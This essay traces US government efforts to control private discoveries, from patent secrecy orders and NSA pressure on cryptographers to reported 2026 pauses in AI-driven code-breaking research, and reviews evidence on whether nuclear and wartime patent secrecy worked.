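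The Act applies only to patent applications, so it does not cover a scientist who publishes her work in a journal, a programmer who posts code online or a company that keeps its method as a trade secret. The director of the National Security Agency acknowledged in 1979 that if one inventor had published in academic journals, "there would have been no question of a secrecy order."

The House committee considered this unfair to outsiders, who must choose between "presenting their discoveries to the public without ownership protection" and risking government control. It is also an odd way to protect secrets, because an inventor who applies for a patent may be silenced while a less cautious one can publish the same idea without applying.

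American law even lets an inventor publish her idea first and still get a patent, as long as she applies within a year. Nestor argues that the America Invents Act, which changed the patent system in 2013, made this more attractive, because disclosing an idea early now prevents a rival's later publication from defeating the inventor's application. But the gap existed before the Act, since the previous law also allowed a year between publication and filing.

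Commercial inventors have a good reason not to publish before filing for a patent. China and many European countries have much stricter rules on earlier disclosure than the United States, so an inventor who publishes first may be unable to patent the invention there. The Act is therefore most likely to affect companies and individuals who want to sell an invention internationally, and least likely to affect academics and hobbyists.

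A secrecy order also has limited reach over other people with the same idea. If a second inventor applies for a patent on an invention already under an order, the order covers her application too. But unlike the born-secret rule, the Act does not cover her idea if she never applies, and she commits no crime by publishing it without knowing about the order. Most inventions made abroad are out of reach because the Patent Office does not show applications for them to the defence agencies.

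All this matters less for a new missile part, whose maker needs a patent because customers can take the part apart and copy it. A company that runs a secret method on its own computers and sells only the results can earn money from the method for years without applying for a patent.

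## How has the government tried to control private discoveries in cryptography?

Cryptography is the closest precedent for government control of an algorithm. Encryption turns a message into text that only someone with the right key can read, and its strength usually depends on a mathematical problem that nobody can solve in a practical amount of time. A discovery in the field may so be a few pages of mathematics that anyone with a computer can use. Until the 1970s, the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the government's own, did most of the advanced American research. When universities and companies began working on cryptography, the agency had little legal power over them.

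Cryptography has no equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act. The House Committee on Government Operations reported in 1980 that it found "no shred of evidence" that private ideas in the field are secret from birth. It also found no law, policy or regulation that put private research under the NSA's control. The agency has mostly had to rely on patent secrecy orders, export rules, research funding and persuasion.

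### Grants and a letter about export law

The NSA's first disputes with outside researchers were about research funding. In 1975 a researcher told the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of the basic science in American universities, that only the NSA could lawfully fund work on cryptography. The foundation's lawyers looked but found no such law, and the NSA's own legal office didn't know of one either. In April 1977 two NSA officials visited the foundation and suggested that a presidential directive gave the NSA "control" over all cryptographic work. An NSF official replied that he had already looked into this. According to his notes, the visitors later said they would have to get a law passed. The foundation agreed to send the NSA grant proposals for technical comment but refused to accept secret reviews that opposed a project without giving a reason.

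In July 1977 an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional society that publishes journals and runs conferences. He warned that academic scientists could be prosecuted under the export laws for discussing their cryptography research. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations treated cryptographic devices as munitions and required a licence to export technical data about them. Sharing such data with a foreigner counted as an export, even at a meeting inside the United States.

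Published information was exempt from the licence requirement, but a footnote made authors responsible for getting any government approval they needed before publishing. A researcher could therefore read the rules to mean either that publishing removed the need for a licence or that publishing without approval was illegal.

After an investigation, the Senate's intelligence committee concluded that Meyer had written as a member of the society, without prompting from NSA officials. That may well be true, but a professor who heard about the letter could not have known it, and the export rules Meyer cited were real. In February 1980 the State Department tried to reassure researchers by saying that the rules did not require prepublication review or cover basic theoretical research. But they did cover algorithms "purporting to have advanced cryptologic application", and a good new cipher is likely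 to be both a theoretical result and such an algorithm. By September the department had issued no licences for cryptographic data that year, so the rules probably mattered more as a threat than as a working system of permits.

### The secrecy orders on Davida and Nicolai

In April 1978 the NSA used the patent system against two groups of inventors. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, had invented a cipher device to protect computers from intruders. A foundation that manages the university's patents had applied to patent it in October 1977. On 21 April 1978 Davida, one of his graduate students and the foundation received a secrecy order by post. It said that disclosure "might be detrimental to the national security" but did not give a reason or explain how to appeal.

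Davida told the House Committee on Government Operations that the order was badly suited to a university. He first heard about it by telephone, and several students in his office overheard. His department had a technical report on the work and may already have sent copies to anyone who asked. He had also included some of the material in a grant proposal. The order required him to name the people who had received the report, which would have involved his colleagues, and he worried that he might have to prove he had not leaked it.

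The university's chancellor asked the National Science Foundation for help, and newspapers reported the story. By mid-June the Patent Office had withdrawn the order in a one-paragraph document. Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, called the order a bureaucratic error, because the material had already appeared in the open literature. A middle manager had been able to request the order without senior review.

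A National Science Foundation grant had supported Davida's research, so his invention was not purely private. This makes the NSA's part in the order harder to defend. The committee read the Invention Secrecy Act to mean that when one agency has a property interest in an invention, only that agency may ask for secrecy. If the grant gave the foundation such an interest, the decision belonged to the foundation, which normally wanted its researchers to publish.

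The other order covered a voice scrambler by Carl Nicolai, William Raike and David Miller, which would keep eavesdroppers from understanding radio and telephone conversations. Nicolai accused the NSA of a plan to "limit the privacy of the American people". The agency's reviewers disagreed about whether the device was dangerous, and this time Inman approved the order himself, on the principle that in doubtful cases the agency should "err on the side of national security". The Patent Office lifted the order in October 1978, and the inventors received their patent in February 1980. Inman later complained that their publicist had used the affair to advertise the device, on the reasoning that it was presumably good if the NSA wanted to suppress it.

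Inman responded by requiring a board of senior NSA employees to agree before the agency asked for any secrecy order. The agency also reviewed its old orders and lifted 62 in one year. By 1980 it had seven left, six of them on inventions more than forty years old.

Both 1978 inventions protected information. The NSA worried that good encryption would spread abroad and make foreign messages harder to read, so its interest in collecting intelligence conflicted with American banks' and telephone users' interest in private communications. A secrecy order on a method of attacking encryption would raise a different conflict, because spies could use the method, but the public could also learn from it to stop using a weak system.

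### Inman asks for new powers

In October 1978 Inman gave the journal *Science* the first press interview by any NSA director. He said he wanted a dialogue with academics about options between the extremes of "that's classified" and "that's academic freedom". He indicated that the NSA would like authority similar to the government's power over private nuclear research. Such authority would have extended something like the born-secret rule to a branch of mathematics.

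In a speech in January 1979, Bobby Inman, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), called the government's legal resources for controlling private cryptography "sparse". Export law could stop some equipment and related data from going abroad, but he knew of no limit on publishing private work at home. The patent law applied only to people who wanted patents. He worried that outside researchers might reproduce and publish one of the NSA's code-breaking successes, which would lead foreign governments to improve their ciphers. They might also publish principles that the NSA used in its own devices, making American communications easier to attack.

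Inman said any restriction should cover only "a central core of critical cryptologic information" likely to have a discernible effect on national security, and that the rules should be as clear as secrecy allowed. The government would have to justify each restriction to a judge, perhaps in a special court that could handle secrets, and promptly compensate anyone who lost money. On paper, these safeguards went well beyond those in the Invention Secrecy Act.

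The difficulty was defining the central core. At a congressional hearing in March 1980, Davida testified that theory and application are often nearly the same in computer science, because a programmer can quickly turn a published procedure into a working machine. David Kahn, a historian of codes, thought policing ideas would be impossible and would harm the country more than it helped. Inman agreed that policing ideas would be extraordinarily difficult, and doubted any system could work unless the researchers accepted it.

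He also said that outside researchers had so far produced nothing the government had not already studied. His staff were more worried about what those researchers might discover in the next ten years. If he was right, the NSA was asking for controls while it still had a large lead in the field, and before it could point to a new discovery that had done serious damage. He told the committee that published work had sometimes caused the agency to lose information, but he would not give examples in public.

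A bill introduced in May 1980 would have let the Defense Secretary forbid the publication of information about anything on the munitions list, which included cryptographic equipment, to prevent the information from being exported without authorisation. The House committee considered the bill the most drastic proposal on cryptology in that Congress, and it did not become law.

### Voluntary review of papers

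The NSA was already persuading some people to withhold papers. Cipher Deavours, an editor of the journal *Cryptologia*, told the House Committee on Government Operations about three cases in three years. Robert Morris of Bell Labs withdrew an accepted article on breaking an obsolete cipher machine, evidently after a visit from NSA staff. Scientists at Sandia, a government weapons laboratory, withdrew an offer to submit work on prime numbers after someone pressured their superiors. Deavours himself sent the agency a 100-page paper on how Polish mathematicians had attacked the German Enigma machine before the Second World War, and asked for comments within about two weeks. Three months later someone called and asked him not to publish because "it would hurt us", and Deavours was willing to comply but wanted a decent reason.

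The American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group to find a more orderly arrangement. The National Science Foundation funded the group, which first met in March 1980. Its members included Davida, representatives of mathematical and computing societies, and the NSA's chief lawyer, Daniel Schwartz. Schwartz suggested that the group provisionally assume private research could sometimes endanger national security, because the NSA's evidence was secret and could not be shown to them. In May the group voted seven to one to consider a system of prior restraint, but did not commit itself to recommending one.

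Under a September 1980 draft of the review procedure, the group would define the sensitive information as narrowly as possible, and authors and publishers would voluntarily send papers containing it to the NSA before publication. If the agency's staff objected and could not settle the matter with the author, the paper would go to a committee of five people with security clearances. The NSA's director would appoint two members, and the President's science adviser would choose the other three from outside the government. The committee would advise the director on whether the government should try to stop publication, and the agency would have to act within strict time limits.

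The study group's final report, in February 1981, recommended a trial of voluntary review. Davida dissented. The NSA began to review papers, though it is unclear how many authors submitted them. Because authors faced no penalty for ignoring the system and risked delay or an awkward request if they took part, participation depended on trust, which the events of 1977 and 1978 had damaged.

The system seems to have faded over the following years without anyone formally ending it. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper on ciphers by one of its researchers, Ralph Merkle. John Gilmore, a programmer who had obtained a copy, put it on the internet anyway. Such requests worked only if people chose to comply, and by then a single copy could reach readers around the world within hours.

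The NSA also tried to influence research through funding. In August 1980 the National Science Foundation told Leonard Adleman, a computer scientist who studied which calculations are hard, that it would not pay for parts of his proposed research, which the NSA wanted to fund itself. Inman telephoned Adleman the next day to explain, but Adleman told *Science*, "In the present climate, I would not accept funds from the NSA". He feared that the agency might later classify his results and cut off his money if he objected. His concern was reasonable, because government funding can bring research under executive classification.

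### The export fights of the 1990s

The government next focused mainly on encryption products. Its export rules restricted strong encryption software, and prosecutors investigated the programmer Philip Zimmermann after his free encryption program spread abroad. In *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, the policy analyst Daniel Castro (2026) describes the Clipper Chip of 1993, which would have protected communications while government agencies held keys to read them with authorisation. The computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in it, and the Clinton administration eventually gave up the plan. Researchers also challenged the export rules in the *Bernstein* and *Junger* court cases, and the government relaxed most of the controls by 2000. By then companies needed encryption to do business on the internet, and foreign firms could supply it if American ones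 could not.

### What the AI companies found in 2026

In 2026 the NSA faced the situation Inman had worried about, as private researchers working with AI models at a few large companies made discoveries that could threaten widely used codes. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement saying that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic 2026). The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the government's standards for post-quantum cryptography, a newer kind of encryption that should withstand attacks by quantum computers.

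The companies reported the discoveries to the government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and decided not to publish their methods. They were also adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Both companies planned to move their own systems to post-quantum encryption by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

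The statement did not mention a pause in research or a request from the NSA. It argued that companies should test what their models can do before releasing them, because finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. It also cited Shafi Goldwasser, a leading cryptographer, who had written that week that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. Including her argument in a statement coordinated with the government suggests that not everyone was content with how the research was going.

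According to *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026), The Information first reported a pause at OpenAI, which had kept its AI away from code-breaking mathematics. On 2 December, the NSA publicly urged an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography. The *New York Times* then traced the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic to a request from the NSA.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), published in Axios on 6 December, reported that the Trump administration and the companies had been talking privately since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that works on AI testing, that they were progressing much faster than expected. The companies had not broken encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to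 pause. VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether all of them did.

Some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work. This is a better reason for a pause than the fear that China will make the same discovery independently. A pause would keep companies from producing results that could be stolen, but it wouldn't stop Chinese mathematicians from doing their own research. The risk of theft is also a reason to improve the companies' security, which would protect their other research too.

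Reuters published the most detailed account the same day, which Geo News carried as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Two unnamed people familiar with the matter told Reuters that all three companies had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. Google's work had effectively stopped in November, and one of them said that Anthropic's had been on hold since October. Google and Anthropic did not respond to Reuters, and OpenAI referred it to the joint statement.

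### The proposed rules and the NSA's reply

According to Reuters' sources, the NSA was considering longer-lasting restrictions and had shared its proposals with the companies. Under the proposals, people in the AI industry would need government security clearances for sensitive work on cryptography, and the NSA would see any significant findings from AI-backed code-breaking first. Other measures would limit the ability of commercial AI users to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.

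Giving the government a first look at AI results would resemble the voluntary review of 1981, but it could begin much earlier. An academic in the 1980s sent the NSA a finished paper she hoped to publish, whereas an AI company might have to report a result as soon as its model produced it, even if the company never planned to publish. The 1980 draft included time limits and a committee with a majority from outside the government. Nobody has reported equivalent safeguards in the 2026 proposals, although the final version could include them.

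The clearance requirement would probably change the research more. Companies employ cryptographers from many countries, and they would have to seek exemptions or limit the work to American staff. One of the sources told Reuters that some foreign cryptographers could have their own work classified and no longer be allowed to read it. The born-secret rule creates the same problem for uncleared physicists, but cryptography has no such rule.

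Limits on commercial users would also affect people outside the companies, such as a university researcher who may depend on a commercial model to check whether a proposed cipher is safe. A model that refuses to look for weaknesses cannot help her much. Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat* (2026) described an NSA directive that would cut academics off from AI tools for encryption research, but Reuters had not established that the proposals were an order, or how widely the agency meant to apply them. The joint statement does show that Anthropic and OpenAI were already adding their own restrictions.

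The NSA did not comment for the Reuters story, but two days later it disputed the accounts of a request to pause code-breaking research, as Barrett (2026) reported on 8 December in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*. The denial counts against those reports, which rest largely on unnamed sources. But several news organisations reported a request, and the companies acknowledged consulting closely with the government. An agency could also ask for a halt to one narrow kind of research and still believe it was not slowing AI. The public evidence makes some sort of request likely, but its wording and force are unknown.

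### On what legal authority?

The NSA needs no special power to ask a company to stop a line of research. The company may agree because it shares the officials' concern, wants to keep their goodwill or fears what they will do if it refuses. The legal position would change if officials backed the request with a threat. No public account describes such a threat, but the companies may have felt some pressure. VandeHei reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows and occasionally slows them, and that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models". He compared this to a secret regulatory regime but did not identify the models or a legal basis for the decisions.

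The government would need legal authority to impose a binding rule, and the powers that Inman found inadequate in 1979 are still poorly suited to controlling private discoveries. Executive classification covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls. The NSA could classify its own analysis of a company's discovery, but that would not clearly make the company's original notes secret. The criminal law on disclosing code-breaking information applies to information that is already classified. A patent secrecy order requires a patent application, and a company can keep its methods confidential without filing one. The Atomic Energy Act does not cover cryptography.

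Export control is the most likely existing source of authority. Reuters noted that the Commerce Department, rather than the NSA, has historically guarded against the spread of American cryptographic technology. Export rules can restrict what a company shares with foreigners, including its foreign employees, but they are less suited to stopping an American company's American staff from doing research in the United States.

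The government could also obtain control by agreement. If a company signed a contract to do code-breaking research for the NSA, its results could become information produced for the government, which officials could classify. Staff who accepted clearances and received secret briefings would also have to protect what they learned, and it might become hard to separate their own ideas from the government's. The Atomic Energy Commission used a no-cost contract in this way with KMS Fusion. IBM had a similar experience in the 1970s, when it designed the government's standard cipher for unclassified data. An IBM participant told a government workshop that the company had inadvertently used classified design principles and that the NSA had asked it not to reveal them, a request the designers accepted.

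An agreement would bind only the companies and people who accepted it. A clearance rule for the whole industry would also have to cover a start-up that refused to sign, an academic with her own computers and anyone who downloaded a capable model. Such a rule would probably require a new law, or at least a much broader reading of an existing one. Reuters could not determine whether the NSA had formal requirements in mind, how the government would impose them or which agency would enforce them. Democracy Now! also reported that the agency's legal authority was unclear. It is also unclear whether a company could appeal to a court, how long a restriction would last and whether anyone would be compensated.

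### Who should decide?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended the government's role in a podcast released on 6 December. He called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said that encryption was something of a special case because the government had such a strong interest in it. He said the government had "correctly" decided that it should determine how companies do this work and who sees the results and when. He also said that this would require "a new level of closeness in partnership" between the government and the companies (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI's Altman says US government to oversee cryptography*).

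There is a good case for this view. A company that finds a serious weakness in a cryptographic method cannot easily judge which hospitals, banks or military systems depend on it, or which foreign intelligence services might already know about the weakness. The NSA can judge these things better than almost anyone, and the harm from a careless release would fall mostly on people outside the company. A rule that applied to every company would also keep cautious ones from falling behind reckless ones.

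But Altman's argument supports government control over disclosure more strongly than control over research. A company could keep studying a weakness under tight security and let officials decide when to announce it. He also speaks for a company that already has close access to the government. A small competitor or an academic who had to wait for a clearance might find the partnership less attractive.

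Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that the NSA's effort would fail because foreign AI companies would carry out the research that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. An anonymous source told Reuters that Anthropic had lost nearly two months to the pause, and that some estimates put Chinese AI models only 90 days behind American ones. If the same gap applied to cryptography, the pause would have used up about two-thirds of the American lead.

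That calculation is only suggestive, because a country's models may be three months behind in general ability but much further behind, or not behind at all, in one branch of mathematics. A pause that delays an attack by six months can also be useful if organisations replace the vulnerable encryption in that time, even though others eventually make the same discovery. Soghoian's objection is much stronger against a permanent system of clearances, which would still need a justification long after any lead had disappeared. In his Democracy Now! interview he also criticised the rushed upgrade and said that the government should provide much clearer information.

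Castro, of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, objects that the rules could make Americans less safe. Cryptographers trust a method because many people have tried to break it and failed. If fewer people may look for weaknesses, more will remain for criminals and foreign governments to find. He wants to preserve open research and responsible disclosure, in which a researcher privately warns those who can fix a flaw before publishing it. *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that large companies and independent experts also argued that controls on research would harm national security.

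Castro adds that the NSA has damaged trust in its advice. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 showed that the agency had secretly sought to weaken cryptographic protections, including by influencing a federal standard for generating keys, and the government later withdrew the algorithm. This history matters for the proposal to give the NSA a first look at findings, because an agency that both breaks codes and protects them may be tempted to keep a new weakness for its own use. In this case the NSA did warn the public, sooner than even the companies had expected, according to VandeHei. But a rule giving it first access to every later discovery would rely on it to do the same even when a weakness was more useful for spying.

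Responsible disclosure also shows why a short period of secrecy is easier to defend in cryptography than in most sciences. The secrecy gives people time to stop using the affected system, and once they have, the weakness is mostly useless to an adversary, except that it could still expose old encrypted messages the adversary has stored. In 1978 the public had nothing to gain from waiting, because the NSA tried to suppress inventions that would have helped people protect their messages. In 2026 people may gain from a delay if they use it to upgrade, but the government needs to tell them enough about the danger to persuade them to do so.

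## Has secrecy on private ideas worked, and what has it cost?

Whether secrecy keeps an idea from foreign rivals is a separate question from how it affects research at home. An order could hide an invention from both foreign and American engineers, or it could hide it from American competitors but not from a foreign spy. Most of the evidence on foreign rivals comes from nuclear weapons, and most of the evidence on research at home comes from patents.

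The nuclear secrets that rivals wanted mostly belonged to the government. Their history still matters for private ideas, because a secret that leaked from a guarded laboratory would probably have been harder to keep in a university or company.

### How other countries got the bomb

Eight countries have openly tested nuclear weapons. Most experts believe Israel has them too. South Africa built a few and later dismantled them.

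| Country | First nuclear test | First full hydrogen bomb test | Notable outside help |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | 1952 | British and refugee scientists |
| Soviet Union | 1949 | 1955 | Spies in the Manhattan Project |
| United Kingdom | 1952 | 1957 | British scientists' work in the Manhattan Project |
| France | 1960 | 1968 | Mostly its own work |
| China | 1964 | 1967 | Soviet assistance in the 1950s |
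| India | 1974 | Claimed in 1998 | A Canadian research reactor |
| Pakistan | 1998 | None | Stolen centrifuge designs |
| North Korea | 2006 | Claimed in 2017 | Centrifuge technology from Pakistan |

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked at Los Alamos with the British team, gave the Soviet Union detailed information about the first bombs. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites an estimate that he sped up the Soviet bomb by six months to two years. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, interviewed in Salon's *The Spy Who Changed Everything* (2017), thought the spies had saved one or two years at most, because his country still had to build the reactors and make the plutonium. Flerov had a reason to play down the spies, but the two estimates agree fairly well. Without the spies, the Soviet Union would probably have tested a bomb by about 1951, early in the CIA's 1946 forecast of 1950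 to 1953.

Much of the value of the stolen information was in showing Soviet scientists where to look. Igor Kurchatov, who led their programme, couldn't tell his colleagues about the spies. According to Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), which draws on the historian David Holloway, he suggested promising lines of research at meetings, and the physicists then did the work themselves.

Fuchs was much less useful on the hydrogen bomb, because the American design he knew about did not work. If the Soviet Union had relied on it, Hans Bethe wrote in a memorandum quoted by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), "it must have led to the same failure." In 1951, long after Fuchs had left, Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found the idea that worked. The United States reached the hydrogen bomb more than three years before the Soviet Union, according to Time's *The Master Spy Who Failed*.

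How Soviet scientists caught up on the hydrogen bomb is still disputed. Bend Bulletin's *Did a spy at Los Alamos give Soviets the H-bomb?* (2009) reported on a book that blamed another spy, but noted that earlier histories had documented no major spying on the American project. If Soviet physicists worked out the bomb on their own, even perfect secrecy would have gained the United States only a few years.

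In 1970 a task force of scientists advising the Pentagon, including Teller, reviewed this record. It wrote that neither Britain nor China was "long delayed" in developing hydrogen weapons, despite elaborate secrecy in both superpowers (Defense Science Board, 1970). China developed them less than three years after its first nuclear test. The task force guessed that tightly controlled information stays secret for perhaps five years on average, and advised the Pentagon not to rely on more than one year of secrecy for anything vital. It also thought secrecy might sometimes work better against America's friends than against its enemies.

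These figures were guesses by experienced people. The hydrogen bomb fits them only loosely, since the Soviet Union took about four years to match the 1951 idea and China took sixteen. The idea reached the American public after 28 years, when *The Progressive* printed Morland's article.

### The Nth Country Experiment

In the spring of 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory began testing how well secrecy protected the design of nuclear weapons. It asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design one from public sources, as if they worked for the "Nth country", whichever country might get the bomb next. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966.

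The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that collects declassified documents, describes the rules. The physicists had to avoid classified information, but they could use the laboratory's computers for calculations. They had to communicate with their supervising committee in writing, so that no one's facial expression gave them a clue. The weapon had to be powerful enough to change a small country's foreign relations. The physicists could assume that the country had workshops, explosives plants and enough money for one kind of special nuclear material.

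The physicists chose plutonium. Two reviewers later remarked that this was the more interesting scientific problem, and that a real government might have wanted quicker results. After about three person-years of work, the physicists had a design detailed enough for a machine shop to build. The bomb would have been too big for a missile but small enough for an aircraft or a truck. Nobody built it, but James Frank, an experienced weapons designer, told Dobson that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", roughly as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

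The experiment is strong evidence that by the mid-1960s secrecy could not stop a small, capable team from designing a basic nuclear weapon. But Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have succeeded, because the laboratory had selected these three from the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. The team also knew from the start that a bomb was possible, unlike the wartime scientists, and could read two decades of published work on explosives and reactors. The three physicists wrote that they saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without testing it.

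Frank thought that even a stolen set of blueprints would convey only part of the knowledge a weapons programme needs. The rest is tacit knowledge, the practical skill people gain by doing the work and talking to others who have done it. Theft is therefore less useful than it looks, but censoring documents also protects less of the important knowledge than officials may assume.

The physicists in the experiment needed security clearances because, under the Atomic Energy Act, any weapon design they produced would be Restricted Data from the moment they created it. The Energy Department still withholds most of their report, including the list of unclassified publications they read. In an interview with D'Agostino (2021), Wellerstein accepted that some explicit nuclear information is valuable, but suggested that the tiny deletions in old documents probably have little effect on proliferation.

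### Centrifuge technology

The United States tried to keep gas centrifuges secret even though other countries did much of the research. Burr (2015) recounts that in 1954 American officials in occupied West Germany blocked the sale of three low-capacity centrifuges to Brazil, which got them a few years later anyway. The Austrian engineer Gernot Zippe, whom the Soviet Union had captured in the war, solved some of the main technical problems there. After his release he went to the University of Virginia and repeated the work in an unclassified project. An American secrecy rule could not have prevented his original work, because he did it in the Soviet Union.

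A February 1960 study by Union Carbide, an Atomic Energy Commission contractor, estimated that an advanced industrial country would need about five years to make weapons material with centrifuges, and a non-industrial one with foreign help would need eight. In 1960 and 1961 the American, British, Dutch and West German governments agreed to classify further centrifuge work. This was the background to the commission's 1961 rule for private American centrifuge companies. John McCone, the commission's chairman, thought controlling the secret might be almost impossible but was "worth trying".

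Press leaks about the negotiations made centrifuges better known around the world. About fifteen years later Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist working in the Netherlands, copied the designs of Urenco, the British, Dutch and German enrichment company. Physics Today's *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* links his decision to help Pakistan to India's 1974 nuclear test. Khan's network bought the necessary equipment abroad and later supplied Iran and North Korea.

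Political scientists and engineers disagree about how much the stolen designs mattered. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argued that nearly any state could now build a basic centrifuge without foreign help. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he found 14 countries that had acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources. But *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation* describes Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea as unable to make centrifuges on their own and dependent on illicit purchases.

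Both accounts may be right, but about different countries. A government in a hurry might also steal a design its engineers could eventually have worked out, so the theft alone does not prove they needed it. Kemp acknowledged in MIT News' *3 Questions* that some states struggle to run a research programme at all, giving Libya as an example and Iraq as a possible second.

### Secrecy or scarce material?

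Only eight countries have tested a nuclear bomb in eighty years, but that count cannot show how much secrecy helped keep the number low. A country without a bomb may lack the design, the special nuclear material or any wish to have one. Kemp pointed out that most countries with centrifuges never went on to build weapons.

The Atomic Energy Act covers methods of producing nuclear material as well as weapon designs, so secrecy about centrifuges may have made weapons harder to build by helping to keep enriched uranium scarce. But countries that knew the method also had to get industrial materials without arousing suspicion, as the nuclear analyst David Albright explained at a Wilson Center event. He said that a German company had become a key supplier to Iraq.

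The Nth Country Experiment assumed that the country could obtain plutonium, which was much harder than designing the weapon. A few physicists could produce the design, but the report estimated that making the plutonium would require plants costing about $60 million, several hundred employees and about $10 million a year.

The later history of the hydrogen bomb supports the same conclusion. Wellerstein's *From classified to commonplace* describes how the bomb's secret, once an icon of nuclear secrecy, now appears on the internet and in children's textbooks. Yet since 1979 only India and North Korea have joined the countries that claim to have tested a hydrogen bomb, and both already had their own weapons material. If ignorance of the general principle had been the main obstacle, more countries would probably have followed. The engineering details are still secret, though, and that may slow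 some programmes.

On balance, the nuclear record suggests that secrecy delayed countries capable of building nuclear weapons by a few years, but that scarce fissile material and a lack of motive did more to limit how many countries built them.

### Patents in the Second World War

Patent records offer a better way to measure the domestic harm from secrecy, because they show what companies invented before and after an order. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) studies the wartime programme that preceded the Invention Secrecy Act. The Patent Office issued about 11,200 secrecy orders, roughly one for every 25 applications, on many subjects, including radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. At the height of the war, it ordered secrecy for more than half of the applications in some of these fields. It cancelled most of the remaining orders on 30 November 1945.

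Gross used archives to identify about three-quarters of the orders and matched them to patent records from 1920 to 1979. He left out Manhattan Project patents, which stayed secret for much longer. He then compared companies' patenting before and after the war according to the share of their wartime applications that had become secret.

Companies with a high share of their applications in a field under secrecy were more likely to stop patenting there. Gross's model implies that a company with all its applications in a field under secrecy would be 27 percentage points less likely to patent in that field in 1946–50 than one with almost none, after allowing for pre-war patenting. The gap was still about 25 points in the late 1950s. For small companies, it was 67 points in 1946–50. The effect was not significant for companies with contracts from the government's wartime research office, perhaps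 because they still had a customer.

A company that stops patenting may still be inventing and keeping its results as trade secrets. Gross thought a real fall in research was more likely, because small companies reacted more than large ones, which usually find it easier to switch to trade secrecy. Either response would deprive other inventors of published information.

He also tested whether secrecy held back later inventions. Because most orders ended together, an application from 1940 could stay secret for five years but one from mid-1945 for only a few months. He compared the secret patents from each year with ordinary patents of the same type and year. Among companies without those research contracts, this comparison showed that secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely to be cited by later patents than those filed in 1940. He found no such difference across all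 companies together. The gap came mainly from citing patents filed three or four years afterwards and then faded, so secrecy seems to have delayed further work without causing the original ideas to be forgotten.

Secrecy also kept some products off the market. Gross searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for 572 new chemical terms from wartime patents. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions, compared with about a tenth of those from ordinary patents. By 1949 there was no significant difference.

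The wartime secrecy orders appear to have kept information out of print. New technical words from secret patents became noticeably more common in other patents and in books only from 1945, when the orders ended. But this does not show that foreign governments were unaware of the inventions, since spies could have copied documents without publishing them. Other wartime security rules may also have helped keep the words out of print.

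Gross could not measure the programme's effect on American invention as a whole. The most heavily affected fields grew quickly both before and after the war. The orders clearly hurt some companies, but government spending or competitors' work may have made up for part of the loss.

### Patents under the 1951 Act

de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2024), in *Do patents enable disclosure?*, studied more recent orders. They found 2,542 patents filed between 1982 and 2000 that had been under secrecy orders and later issued. Nobody can cite a patent while it is secret, so the researchers looked one step back, at the older published patents on which the secret inventions had built.

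They compared these with similar older patents that had led to an ordinary, published invention. The two groups matched in technical field, filing year, and number of citations received up to the date of the secrecy order. If publishing an invention helps others build on the same line of work, the older patents that led to a secret invention should receive fewer citations than the others after that date.

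The main comparison covered 505 older patents behind inventions that had been secret for more than three years, and 1,244 matched patents. While the secrecy orders lasted, patents in the secret group each received about 1.35 fewer citations than the matched patents. The researchers describe this as a 40 percent reduction, based on the average of 3.3 across both groups. Based on the matched group's average of 3.7, the reduction is closer to 36 percent. A statistical model designed for counts gave 29 percent. The gap did not close in the five years after the inventions became public.

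Several checks support the result. Secrecy orders lasting less than a year had no detectable effect, as expected, because ordinary patent applications also stayed unpublished for about that long while examiners considered them. When measured by later patents with similar text instead of citations, the drop was about a quarter. Companies that did no research for the Defense Department also cited the older patents less, so it is harder to argue that the drop came from military contractors no longer filing. The effect was strongest among inventors more than 1,000 kilometres away, who were probably less likely to hear about the work through local contacts.

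The estimate is uncertain because officials do not choose inventions at random, so a secret invention may differ from its match in ways the patent records do not show. The study also covers only orders that agencies eventually lifted, and the inventions they still keep secret may be more sensitive. De Rassenfosse and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to companies that choose secrecy for themselves.

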